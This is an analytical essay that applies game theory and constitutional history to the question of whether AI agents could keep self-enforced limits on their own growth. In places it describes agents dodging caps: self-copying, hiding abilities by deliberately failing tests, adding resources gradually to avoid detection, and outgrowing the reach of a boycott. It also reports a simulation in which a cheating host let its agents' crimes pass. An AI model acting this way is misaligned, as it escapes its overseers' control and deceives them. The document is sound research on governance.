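# Can a society of AI agents sustain self-enforcing limits on its own growth?

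## What would a self-enforced limit on growth be?

A self-enforced limit on growth is a rule that members of a group follow to hold down their own numbers, resources or abilities, even though nobody outside the group would punish them for breaking it. Economists and political scientists have long studied such rules among people, from those governing shared fisheries to constitutions. Such limits are also relevant to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps and choose their own actions, usually using a large language model. Because an agent is software, the number of copies it can run is in principle limited only by the machines available.

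Ten agents might share a pool of 1,000 processors and agree that none will use more than 100. The pool is a common-pool resource, meaning a shared stock from which one user's taking leaves less for the others. If one agent runs 150 processors, the other nine have 850 between them rather than 900. Any of the ten would get more work done with 150 than with 100. Whether the agreement lasts depends on the consequences for an agent that exceeds the limit and on who imposes them.

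### What the limit covers

A growth limit is a rule that caps the number of copies, the resources or the capabilities of an agent or of the whole population. The agreement caps only resources, at 100 processors per agent. An agent that keeps to its 100 processors can still start a second copy of itself, and if the copy counts as a new member with its own allowance, the pair holds 200. An agent can also increase its capability without adding processors, by rewriting its software so that the same hardware does twice the work. The other agents can count copies and processors, but to cap capability they would need to test what an agent can do, and an agent could hide its abilities by deliberately failing the test.

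Limits also differ in what they cap. A cap on each agent does not limit the total if new agents can join. A cap on the total does, say 1,000 processors for the whole population, but the members then have to decide who gives up processors when a new agent joins. A cap on the rate of growth gives the other agents time to notice that one is expanding, but does not keep it small for long. An agent that grows 5 per cent a month doubles in size in a little over fourteen months.

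### Restraint with other causes

If ten agents each stay at 100 processors, an outside observer cannot tell from that alone what keeps them there. Today the most likely cause is an operator who meters the pool and cuts off any agent that goes over. Such an operator is an external enforcer, meaning a party outside the group, such as a state, that can punish members who break the group's rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the agents that will run heating and energy in buildings. Higher-order rules would bind every agent, whoever built it, and a computer model of the building would check each command before it reached the equipment. This may well be a good way to govern agents, but it is not self-enforcement, because machinery separate from the agents does the checking and the agents' own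 reactions to a breach play no part.

Restraint can also come from inside the group without being mutual. If one of the ten agents becomes strong enough to shut down the other nine, it can hold them to 100 processors each. But nothing limits its own growth, so the size of the population depends on that agent's goals.

Some agents may not want to grow. An agent whose task needs 60 processors has no use for 150. This restraint lasts only as long as the task, and agents that had never prepared to resist growth would not stop a newcomer that wanted more. Other agents may want more but be unable to get it, because the machines are full or their software blocks the request. Ghoroghi, following older research on multi-agent systems, distinguishes regimentation, which makes violations impossible by design, from enforcement, which detects and punishes them. An agent that cannot exceed 100 processors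 is not following a rule. But if the agents imposed that restriction themselves and could remove it, one still has to explain why they keep it.

A rule is self-enforcing when, without an external enforcer, each party finds it best to keep the rule given how the others would respond to a breach. Suppose the operator of the ten agents is gone, no agent dominates, and all of them are able and eager to take more. The limit is self-enforced if they still stop at 100 because each expects that, if it took more, the other nine would respond in a way that left it worse off.

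On this account, a rule's wording has little effect by itself. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, argue that people act on how they expect others to behave. In their example, Americans drive on the right because they expect oncoming drivers to do so and want to avoid a crash. A law that put women on the right and men on the left would be just as easy to write down, but it would fail because the expectations it created would give nobody a reason to obey.

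### Who enforces against the enforcer?

The ten agents might prefer to build an eleventh that holds the power switch and cuts off any agent that exceeds the cap. But the eleventh agent could take processors for itself or sell exemptions. A twelfth could watch the eleventh, but then somebody would have to watch the twelfth. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), is about this regress. In the pessimistic reading it draws from the Roman poet Juvenal, enforcement is impossible because it needs an endless supply of guardians.

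*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which language-model agents talk, work, vote and sometimes commit crimes, and divided the agents among three organisations. One organisation hosted the central service that checked every action. While the host was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The agents it wronged did not retaliate, and none proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation, although the town's rules allowed it. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the paper's three authors designed the protocol behind that record, and the agents had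 no means of attacking it, so the comparison is somewhat biased in the shared record's favour.

Hurwicz rejected the pessimistic reading. Some enforcement needs no guardian, such as the devices in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by conviction. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption, and the voters are themselves subject to the guards whom the supervisor oversees. In his simplest example, one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. The first also watches the third, so every guard is watched without adding a fourth.

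Hurwicz says the circle works only if watching a guard makes him honest. It would fail if the three guards agreed to split the treasure, so one has to show that each guard does better by stopping the next than by joining in. Greif and Kingston require the same of any norm against cheating. They add that those who punish must know whom to punish and when, and must have the means and a motive to do it, and that the offender must be unable to escape. In the case of the ten agents, the other nine must be able to see the extra fifty processors, agree that they count as a breach, and find it worthwhile to respond together.

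### Two agents and many rounds

Game theory offers a way to check whether the benefits of a response of this kind outweigh its drawbacks. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In the smallest useful case, two agents each choose in every round whether to restrain themselves or expand. The table gives the payoffs, with the first agent's payoff first.

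| | Second agent restrains | Second agent expands |
|---|---|---|
| First agent restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent expands | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agents meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by expanding whatever the other does. An agent that expands gets 5 instead of 3 if its partner holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner expands. Both therefore expand and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if they both held back.

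Repetition changes the sum. Suppose that both agents start with restraint and that any breach ends cooperation for good, so that both expand in every round afterwards. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. The weight is low if the agent is impatient, or if it thinks the relationship may soon end. Permanent restraint is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A breach brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Restraint is at least as good when

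3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. A breach gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, and when δ is 1/2 the weighted losses add up to exactly 2. When δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and a breach is worth 14.

The threat is also credible. Once cooperation has ended, an agent that expects its partner to expand does best to expand too, so no outside party has to force either agent to carry out the punishment. However, the model assumes that a breach doesn't change the next round's payoffs, and compounding growth would change them.

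It also assumes that the table lists every move. Hurwicz denied that an ordinary equilibrium enforces itself, because the usual analysis counts only legal moves and a player may gain from an illegal one. He asked analysts to study the "true game", which contains everything the players can do. The table here includes expansion, but not forging the meter readings or seizing the partner's processors. A limit is self-enforcing only if a player also does better by keeping it than by making those moves.

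### Why patience is not enough

Mutual restraint is one of many equilibria of the repeated game. Unlimited expansion is another, at every value of δ, because an agent that expects the other to expand in every round gains nothing by holding back alone. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them, on average, more than the others could force it down to, which in this game is 1. The pattern may be quite unfair. One agent could expand in every second round while its partner always held back, for averages of 4 and 1.5, and the partner might still go along because 1.5 is more than 1.

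Patience therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure that players choose it, and laboratory evidence on people supports this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the choices of 2,415 subjects who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known chance of continuing after each round. Cooperation was more common where it could be an equilibrium, but it became the norm only where it was still a good choice for a player unsure what the partner would do. With the payoffs in the table above, their fitted equation predicts that about 43 per cent of subjects in their fifteenth repeated game would show restraint in the opening round when the chance of continuing is one half, and about 75 per cent when it is 0.9. One half is the lowest chance at which restraint can be an equilibrium, so at that threshold more than half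 of experienced players would open by expanding. Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience.

Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the number of agents grows. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that the standard theorems let patience rise without limit while the number of players stays fixed. In a large population, players may be very patient but still not patient enough relative to the size of the group, and the results are then quite different. Members of a large group also tend to see only what their own partners do, and at least a few may not respond to incentives as the theory assumes. Wolitzky adds that, as in online marketplaces, a trader who can quit and return under a new name never has to accept worse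 terms than a newcomer gets, which limits how severe any punishment can be.

### Agents under operators today

So far this is theory, with some evidence from people and one simulation. Existing populations of AI agents do not yet test it, because their rules come from outside. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026), Lee, Bu and colleagues require four properties of an AI agent society: objectives that belong to the individual agents, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale with complexity. They define rules and governance as constraints that come from the "societal system or platform" hosting the agents. That phrase could cover rules that a society makes for itself, but the platform provider carries out the remedies they describe, including allocation caps for agents that monopolise a scarce resource. They also judge that no population yet has all four properties in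 full.

Moltbook is a social network whose participants are AI agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports data on more than 120,000 of them. On 8 February 2026 the platform limited each new agent to three posts, twenty comments and one new community in its first day, and the average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to about 4. The cap worked at once, though it limited activity rather than copies or computing power. The agents played no part in imposing it. They fetched their instructions from Moltbook's server every thirty minutes, and the researchers found no evidence that agents enforced community norms on one another.

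People also shape the individual agents. *When Agents Talk*, a 2026 study of manipulation on Moltbook, traces the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting habits to configuration files that human operators write. Meta bought the platform in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and within days new terms of service made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today.

Emergence World came closer to a society without an enforcer. In its first season, agents could pass laws and report crimes, but the reports had no effect. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, five worlds with the same starting conditions, each using a different model or mix of models, ended anywhere from stable government by discussion to the death of all ten agents. But the designers had chosen not to enforce the laws, and one party ran every agent and the engine that applied the rules.

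## How can a rule hold with no one above those it binds?

Political scientists have mostly asked this question about rulers. A king who commands the courts and the army can break a promise to his subjects, who have no one above him to appeal to. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated policing citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. On this view, a ruler respects a limit when he expects enough of his subjects to resist together if he crosses it, and each subject resists only if they expect others to do the same.

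### A ruler and two groups

Weingast's game has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can leave both groups alone, take from both, or take from one and give the other a share. Both groups see what he has done, then decide simultaneously whether to resist. A group that resists loses something whether or not the resistance works, and it works only if both groups join in.

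Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned the game into a laboratory experiment. In their version, when the ruler takes from a group, it loses 6 but he gains only 3, because the taking destroys the rest. If he takes from only one group, he passes 1 of his 3 to the other. The illustrative table below combines these amounts with some assumed ones: the ruler starts with 6 and each group with 8, a group that resists loses 1, and the ruler gets nothing if both groups resist. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ruler, A and B, in that order.

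| The ruler | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |
| takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| takes from A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler and the two groups, A and B, interact only once. If the ruler takes from both groups, each does best to do whatever the other does. Resisting gets A 7 instead of 2 if B also resists, but 1 instead of 2 if B doesn't. The groups may therefore both resist or both surrender, depending on what each expects the other to do.

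If the ruler takes from A and pays B, expectations no longer matter, because B gets 9 by staying out, whatever A does, and less by resisting. A can work out that B will stay out, so it doesn't resist, since resisting alone would fail and leave it worse off. The ruler ends with 8, more than the 6 he gets by leaving everyone alone.

When played once, the game therefore has three equilibria. In one, the ruler takes from both groups because each expects the other to give in. In the other two, he takes from one group and pays off the other. Taking from neither group is not an equilibrium, even though it gives the three players 22 in total, compared with 19 when he takes from one group and 16 when he takes from both.

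The ruler can be restrained when the game is repeated. In Weingast's solution, both groups resist any taking, whichever of them is the victim. If either ever fails to resist, mutual defence ends and the ruler takes from both in every later round. If the ruler offers B a share of what he has taken from A, accepting is worth 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ) to B and joining A in resistance is worth 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ), where δ is again the weight on the next round. By accepting, B gains 2 once but loses 6 in every later round, because A no longer helps defend it. B therefore does at least as well by resisting when δ ≥ 1/4, the same threshold that Cason and Mui give.

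However, the ruler can also exploit A forever at any value of δ, because A doesn't resist if it expects no help, and B then has no resistance to join.

Cason and Mui's experiment suggests that people find the good equilibrium hard to reach. In the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated 69 per cent of attempts to take from both responders. Leaders learned from this, and 95.5 per cent of their later transgressions targeted one responder and paid the other. Leaders did this less often when they faced the same responders repeatedly than in one-off encounters, but still at least half the time.

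One reason is that a leader can also use repetition, by punishing a beneficiary who resists. In 13 of the eight-round games in which exploitation became the norm, both responders had resisted in the first round. In ten of those 13, the leader then made the former beneficiary the new victim. When the experimenters reshuffled the responders' labels every round, so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often. Private messages between the responders also reduced exploitation substantially, and the beneficiary's statement of what it intended to do mattered most. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a small group and found the same rates of resistance and exploitation in the repeated game.

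### Written rules as focal points

In the game, both groups recognize a transgression, but real groups may not. Group A may regard a new tax as robbery while group B regards it as ordinary government. If A then resists alone, it suffers the harm of resisting without stopping the tax.

A written constitution can help because both groups know the text and each knows that the other knows it. It serves as a focal point, a publicly known answer that lets parties match their actions without further agreement. Its exact content is partly arbitrary. The ten agents could have settled on a cap of 95 processors each instead of 100, but they all have to treat the same number as the limit.

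Writing a constitution does not by itself create these expectations. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. By contrast, Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery.

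In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) ask how law could work without a government. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who sometimes has a chance to profit at a buyer's expense. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for a round, and the loss is large enough to deter the seller only if both buyers boycott together. But each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating, so without a common standard they would boycott at different times.

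Hadfield and Weingast's remedy is an institution that only classifies acts as breaches or not, and leaves punishment to the buyers. They cite medieval Iceland, which had a Law Speaker to settle what the law was but no central enforcement. This partly answers the old worry about who guards the guardians. The ten agents could appoint an eleventh to declare what counts as a breach without also giving it control of their electricity. Somebody might bribe it, and Hadfield and Weingast say that bribery, or even the expectation of it, can destroy such an order. But the agents could ignore a corrupt announcer, because it would have no power to shut them off.

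The buyers will act on a standard only if it meets demanding conditions. A boycott needs both buyers, and each loses a round of trade by joining, so the standard must cover enough of the conduct that each objects to. It must also be public, clear and free of contradictions, with one recognised authority for doubtful cases, and it must last long enough for today's boycott to bring future benefits. Because no list of rules covers every case, the buyers must be able to predict new rulings from old ones. That requires general principles, reasoning that does not depend on who applies it, and a hearing for those with evidence to offer. Hadfield and Weingast derive these features, which lawyers usually defend as matters of fairness, from what two buyers need in order to boycott together. They add that a state able to enforce anything it liked could do without these features.

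Doubtful cases would be common under a growth limit. A cap of 100 processors does not settle whether a borrowed processor counts, or whether an agent may store an inactive copy of itself. An agent might be fairly sure that another has broken the limit and still not act, because it also has to be sure that the others agree and that they expect it to agree. According to Hadfield and Weingast, a system enforced by its own members can therefore tolerate much less ambiguity than any single member could.

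### Three conditions, and Magna Carta

Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, draw three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution from this literature. The constitution must publicly set limits clear enough that ruler and subjects agree on when he has broken them. It must leave both the ruler and those who bargained with him better off. And it must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. They test these conditions on Magna Carta, which failed in one version and lasted in another.

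In 1215 English barons, angry at the taxes King John had raised for his lost wars in France, seized London and made him accept a 63-chapter charter limiting his power. Within 90 days he had disregarded those limits and the country was back in civil war.

Leeson and Suarez find that the charter of 1215 served all the groups that mattered. Barons, clergy, knights and towns each gained something, and many chapters protected all free men. But the charter was unclear where the two sides disagreed most. John promised to return property he had taken unjustly and to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests, but the text didn't define which seizures were unjust or which customs were evil. Copies reached only a handful of communities. John himself gained only relief from the barons' army. Under chapter 61, a court of 25 barons, chosen by the barons, could seize his property if it found that he had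 broken the charter. Accepting this would have left him with little real power, and he preferred to risk another rebellion.

John died in 1216. The guardians of his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter without the court of 25 and without the clauses on restoring property. In 1217 they added a separate charter setting out the forest law, and ordered in the king's name that the texts be read aloud in the county courts. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his remaining lands in France. The barons agreed to pay for it if he reissued both charters under his own seal. He did so, declaring that he acted of his own free will. Later kings, down to Edward I, confirmed that version unchanged.

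The version of the charter that contained its own enforcement body failed, and the one without it lasted. This fits the theory, in which a harsher limit isn't always a stronger one, because the party under it must still prefer keeping it to fighting. But the case is weak evidence, because several things changed between 1215 and 1225, including the king, and Leeson and Suarez knew the outcome when they judged the clauses. They do answer one rival explanation, that the charter lasted because a noble, William Marshal, was governing for the young Henry. Marshal's reissues removed the provisions that had favoured the nobles most. Even the version that lasted didn't secure perfect obedience, since Henry and his barons were at war again in the 1260s.

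A less famous charter illustrates the condition about including every necessary group. In 1201 John confirmed the right of England's Jews to hold land from the king and to move freely about the country. Edward I expelled them in 1290 at the request of barons, who agreed to a new tax in return. The Jewish community was small, and no rebellion depended on its help. The king and barons made a deal at the expense of a third party, much as the ruler and B do in the last row of the table.

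### What each party can see

The barons knew what John had taken from them, but members of a large population often know only how they themselves have fared. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) shows that this difference matters a great deal. In its model, a ruler divides a fixed revenue each round between himself and many citizens. Protesting is burdensome, and the ruler falls if enough citizens protest.

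If everyone can see how all the revenue is divided, the citizens can hold the ruler to a bargain much as Weingast's two groups do, but they must leave him enough to make keeping it worthwhile. If the revenue is v and the citizens' total share is X, keeping the bargain is worth (v − X)/(1 − δ) to the ruler, while seizing everything once and losing office is worth v. He therefore keeps the bargain only if X is at most δv. When δ is 0.9, the citizens must leave him at least a tenth of the revenue. This is a more exact form of the point that the barons missed in 1215.

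Now suppose each citizen sees only his own share. The ruler can cheat one citizen, who knows it but cannot unseat him alone. If everyone could see a lone protester, the citizens might treat any protest as a signal for all to join. But in a large country, small protests go unnoticed or the police break them up early. Fearon proves that if others can see a protest only when it has more than one participant, the ruler takes everything in every equilibrium where no protests occur.

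A scheduled election can fix this. Everybody knows the date, so everybody knows if the ruler cancels the vote, and they can all treat cancellation as the signal to rebel. If the vote goes ahead, its result pools what each voter knows privately. Instead of having to detect the ruler's misconduct together, citizens only have to notice whether he held the election and left office if he lost.

Noisy information causes a separate problem. In another version of the model, a single citizen can overthrow the ruler but sees only his own welfare, which is sometimes low through bad luck. To keep the ruler honest, the citizen must rebel after every bad round, even if the ruler did nothing wrong. With a revenue of 100, a δ of 0.9, a one in ten chance of bad luck and a cost of 20 for rebelling, Fearon's formulas give the citizen at best an average of 81 a round if he can observe the ruler's choice. If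 he can't, the best average is 70.9 without an election and 72.9 with one. An election saves the cost of rebellion because a ruler who loses it leaves without a fight. But it doesn't make the citizen's information more accurate, so honest rulers still lose office through bad luck, and a ruler who expects less time in office needs a larger share of the revenue to stay honest.

Fearon also describes how rulers get round this by undermining elections gradually. They ban an opponent or add a few fake votes, and no single step is a clear enough signal for rebellion. An agent could evade a growth limit in the same way by adding one processor a week.

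### Bribing or silencing the opposition

Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, argues that this literature puts too much weight on coordination. In his model, citizens always remove a leader who raises taxes above the level he announced, so they have no coordination problem, yet the threat of removal still fails to restrain him. Opposition before he acts can restrain him. He must win a vote in a legislature, either by bribing enough members to pass his proposal or by repressing those who block it, and the voting rule determines how expensive each method is.

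Suppose nine agents vote on whether a tenth may exceed its cap. If one vote in favour is enough, the tenth agent has to bribe only one of them. If the vote must be unanimous, it must either bribe all nine or silence a single opponent. Under majority rule, it must either bribe five or silence five. This is why majority and supermajority rules do better than unanimity in Bandeira's model, although unanimity might seem the strictest safeguard.

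### From rulers to agents

All this work concerns people, and applying it to AI agents is so far theoretical. The would-be ruler becomes any agent that exceeds its cap. The other agents resist by refusing to trade or share resources with it, or to recognise its copies as new members with allowances of their own. The written cap is the focal point, and the bribe is a share of the extra processors.

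Weingast's model fits AI agents imperfectly because its ruler already holds office when the game begins, while an agent that overgrows starts as one of ten equals. In some respects this makes restraint easier. Leeson and Suarez point out that threatening to stop dealing with a cheat works well between private parties but badly against rulers, because most subjects cannot leave the country. Agents that only trade with one another can stop trading with a cheat. A cap among equals also applies equally to everyone, so no party need see it as extortion, as John did.

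How many agents must refuse to trade with the growing agent depends on how much it needs them. Suppose its extra processors earn it 10 a round and its trade with each of the other nine is worth 2. Six refusals would cost it 12 and make the breach unprofitable. If it can buy off four of the nine, only five are left to refuse, and it loses nothing overall. Cason and Mui's results suggest that those five would do better if they could talk privately and if the four could break their bargain without being singled out. But the four would find it hard to hide a refusal to trade from the growing agent.

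Equality also makes it harder to find the culprit. A country has one ruler, so subjects who find money missing know whom to suspect. If one of the ten agents secretly runs 150 processors, the others have about 94 each instead of 100, and each might blame faulty hardware. The agents could borrow Fearon's remedy and publish, on a fixed date, how many processors each has received. If the offender also reports 94, the ten reports add up to about 944 instead of 1,000. The other nine then know that about 56 processors are missing, but not who has them, so they don't know whom to boycott. The agents would also need some way to inspect one another.

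The enforcers' motives differ too. Groups A and B cannot become the ruler, but each of the nine agents could exceed the cap, and some may prefer to let a breach pass and then do the same. In Bandeira's model, legislators oppose a grasping leader partly because one of them may replace him. That motive helps to restrain a ruler, whose office remains to be filled after he is removed. Among agents, the same motive could mean that the group brings down one overgrown member and another takes over its processors.

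The biggest difference is that Weingast's game resets every round. Joint resistance takes back what the ruler took, and he is no stronger the next time. Refusing to trade with an agent does not recover the fifty processors it already controls, and it can use them to depend less on its partners. If its copies do half the work it used to buy from the others, each partner's trade is worth 1 to it instead of 2. It then loses only 9 if all nine partners refuse to trade, less than the 10 it gains, so even a full boycott cannot deter it.

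Human rulers seldom reach that point, because they need other people to carry out their orders. In a 2013 model, Dragu and Polborn attribute a ruler's losses from breaking the law to this dependence. Administrators who dislike an illegal policy can delay carrying it out, so the ruler may do better with a legal policy that they carry out properly. The administrators also face a coordination problem, because the ruler's loss depends on how many of them hold back. An agent that staffs its operations with obedient copies of itself would not depend on administrators who might resist.

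## When do powerful rivals keep a pact?

If a boycott cannot stop an agent that has outgrown its partners, they could pay it to shrink. Suppose its fifty extra processors earn it 10 a round but would earn the other nine agents 20 in total. They could offer it 15 a round to give the processors back, and everyone would be better off. This is an application of the Coase theorem: when rights are clear and nothing obstructs bargaining, people strike whatever deal produces the most, and who held the rights at the start affects only how they divide the proceeds. The political Coase theorem applies the same reasoning to those with power, meaning the capacity to coerce others or resist coercion. Under the political Coase theorem, even a tyrant would choose good policies, because his subjects could pay him to.

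Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why such deals often go unmade. The two sides cannot exchange everything at once, so at least one must promise to deliver something later. The state enforces promises between citizens, but nobody enforces the promises the state makes. A ruler who keeps his power cannot make a binding promise not to use it, and one who gives it up in return for a pension can no longer make his former subjects pay. The large agent has the same problem. If it hands back the processors first, the other nine can stop paying after one round, and if they pay first, it can keep both the payment and the processors.

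Repeated dealing can partly replace enforcement. In Acemoglu's model, citizens invest each round and the ruler then takes as much as he likes. With one choice of parameters, citizens who invest fully produce 100 using effort worth 50, while those who hide their work from the ruler net 10, so citizens will accept a tax of up to 40. The ruler can collect 40 every round, or take all 100 once and get nothing afterwards. He keeps to the tax when 40/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, where δ is the value he places now on a unit of revenue received next round, so δ must be at least 0.6.

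A ruler who gives the next round a weight (δ) of 0.9 easily meets the condition for restraint. But if a rival has a 0.4 chance of displacing him each round whatever he does, that weight falls to 0.54, and he takes everything. If citizens might remove him specifically for cheating, he has more reason to show restraint.

The pact can also fail because there is too much to seize. If δ is 0.55, a tax of 40 a round is worth about 89 to the ruler, less than the 100 he could seize. If the citizens invest less, producing 80 at a cost of 32, they will pay up to 38 a round. That is worth about 84 to him, more than the 80 he could seize, so he keeps the pact. Acemoglu uses this result to explain why a society might settle on taxes that discourage investment. It also means that rivals may sometimes need to limit growth so that keeping the pact is worth more than seizing what has been produced.

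Acemoglu cites Korea as evidence that societies miss profitable bargains. North and South had about the same income per head in 1950, roughly $770, but by the end of the century the South had $12,152 and the North $1,183. He argues that the North's leaders had known for years that their policies were failing and kept them because they profited from them. This is good evidence that ruinous policies can last, but it does not show that the inability to make binding promises was the reason.

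In a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem* (2014), Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas varied how far players could commit themselves. More scope for commitment led to better joint outcomes, even when players had to hand over power to use it, but only large increases made a significant difference. Players cooperated more than the theory predicted when they could commit to little, and less when they could commit to a great deal.

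### Income that depends on peace

Powerful rivals sometimes keep agreements for generations. North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* that most societies have kept order by creating rents, incomes higher than open competition would allow. Each powerful faction gets a privilege, such as a monopoly on some trade, that would lose much of its value if fighting broke out. The result is an elite pact, an agreement that parties with power of their own keep because each would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

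For rivals to keep a pact, their shares of its privileges have to reflect their relative power. Suppose two warlords each earn 10 a year from protected trades. A war would destroy half of the combined 20 and leave the rest to the winner. With even odds, attacking is worth 5 a year on average, so both keep the peace. Now suppose one becomes strong enough to win nine times in ten, and a war would destroy only 6. Attacking is then worth 12.6 to him on average, so he would no longer accept an equal split. He would keep the peace for 13, and the weaker warlord would accept the remaining 7 because fighting would bring him only 1.4 on average.

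Early American banking also depended on rents. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how most states in 1800 restricted the number of banks and shared in the profits. Massachusetts then found that it earned more from taxing small banks than from its dividends as majority owner of a large one. It sold its stake and stopped restricting entry, and by the early 1830s it had more banks than any other state. North and colleagues say that only a handful of developed societies have made this change throughout, relying on competition instead of privilege to keep order.

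A growth limit among agents would resemble the older system. An allowance of 100 processors is valuable only while newcomers cannot claim one, so the members would benefit from keeping others out.

Rents give rivals a reason to avoid a fight, but that reason also weakens their threat to punish a cheat. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) models several elites who take turns leading a country whose ordinary citizens cannot threaten anyone. If a leader refuses to step down, his rivals can only attempt a coup, which also endangers them. He can offer to return to the old arrangement as if nothing had happened. If his rivals preferred that arrangement to a coup before, they still do, so they accept. A leader who foresees this has no reason to leave on time. An agent caught with 150 processors could make the same offer after profiting from them for several months.

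In the model, elections solve the problem even though voters cannot remove anyone. A leader who ignores a result becomes less popular, so the two sides cannot return to their earlier odds of winning a fight, and his rivals have more reason to start one. Agents would similarly need some consequence that an offender could not undo by apologising. One possibility is a public record of breaches that customers consult.

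Bidner and colleagues also find that leaders have less incentive to respect elections when the spoils of office are easy to share out, because they can pay rivals to stay quiet. They use this to explain why countries rich in natural resources tend towards autocracy. Processors are very easy to share out, so a dominant agent might likewise lose less by giving some to the others to keep them quiet than by giving way.

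### Signing before anyone knows who will win

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave another reason why rivals might agree to a limit. People choosing rules that will last for decades cannot tell how those rules will affect them, so each has an interest in rules that would be tolerable from any position. Economists later called this idea the veil of uncertainty.

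Suppose the ten agents expect that without a cap they will race for processors and waste 200 of the 1,000, leaving the winner with 440 and the others with 40 each. If each agent has a one in ten chance of winning, it can expect 80 on average, so all ten would sign a cap that guarantees them 100 each.

Once one agent is clearly ahead, it compares 100 with 440, and having signed the pact doesn't change either number. Uncertainty about their future ranks explains why rivals would agree to a limit, but they need another reason to keep it once they learn those ranks. They can create that reason beforehand, for instance by giving every member a veto that the eventual leader cannot take away.

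Real negotiators usually know something about their prospects when they start. Mittal and colleagues point out that the delegates who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 could see how it would affect their own states' vital interests, and bargained accordingly. They could not foresee how the country would change. Agents that could test one another's speed and count one another's hardware might know even more about their prospects at the start.

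### The balance of free and slave states

The most important question the delegates to the Constitutional Convention could not settle was whether the North or the South would grow faster. In *American Civil War Project*, the summary of an unfinished book, Weingast (2002) argues that the South would not have joined a union that threatened slavery. The Constitution therefore left property law to the states and counted three-fifths of the enslaved population towards the South's seats in the House of Representatives. But these clauses could not protect slaveholders from a large enough antislavery coalition. Each new state brought two senators, so whichever region added states faster could eventually control the Senate.

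The North and South of the United States had an informal limit on each other's growth. After Kentucky joined the Union in 1792 and Tennessee in 1796, there were eight free states and eight slave states. From then until 1850, Congress kept the numbers roughly equal by admitting free and slave states in pairs.

Because the North and South each held half the Senate, either could block any national law. Weingast argues that this made the North's restraint credible. An attack on slavery would have taken much effort and failed, so most Northerners did not try one, and the South did not have to rely on their good intentions. The veto also helped to preserve the balance. A new state needed the Senate's approval, so each section could hold up the other's next state until it had one to match.

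The rule let both sides grow, but only in parallel, much as later treaties capping fleets tied one navy's size to another's. Both sections therefore needed land for new states. In 1819 Missouri was ready to join as a slave state, and no free territory was ready to balance it. The House, where the North had a majority, agreed to admit Missouri only if it gradually freed its slaves, and Southern senators blocked the condition. The two sides compromised in 1820. Maine split from Massachusetts and joined as a free state alongside Missouri, and Congress made the pairing rule explicit and divided the remaining territory between free and slave. Arkansas and Michigan followed in the 1830s, then Florida, Texas, Iowa and Wisconsin in the 1840s.

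California broke the sequence in 1850, joining as a free state without a slave state to match it. By then the balance was hard to restore. The cotton boom had raised the price of slaves so much that slavery was no longer profitable in the West, which left the South with few places to found slave states. Mass immigration was also increasing the North's population, and the voters who decided national elections were becoming less sympathetic to slaveholders. Democratic leaders tried to admit Kansas as a slave state in 1858 but failed amid allegations of voter fraud.

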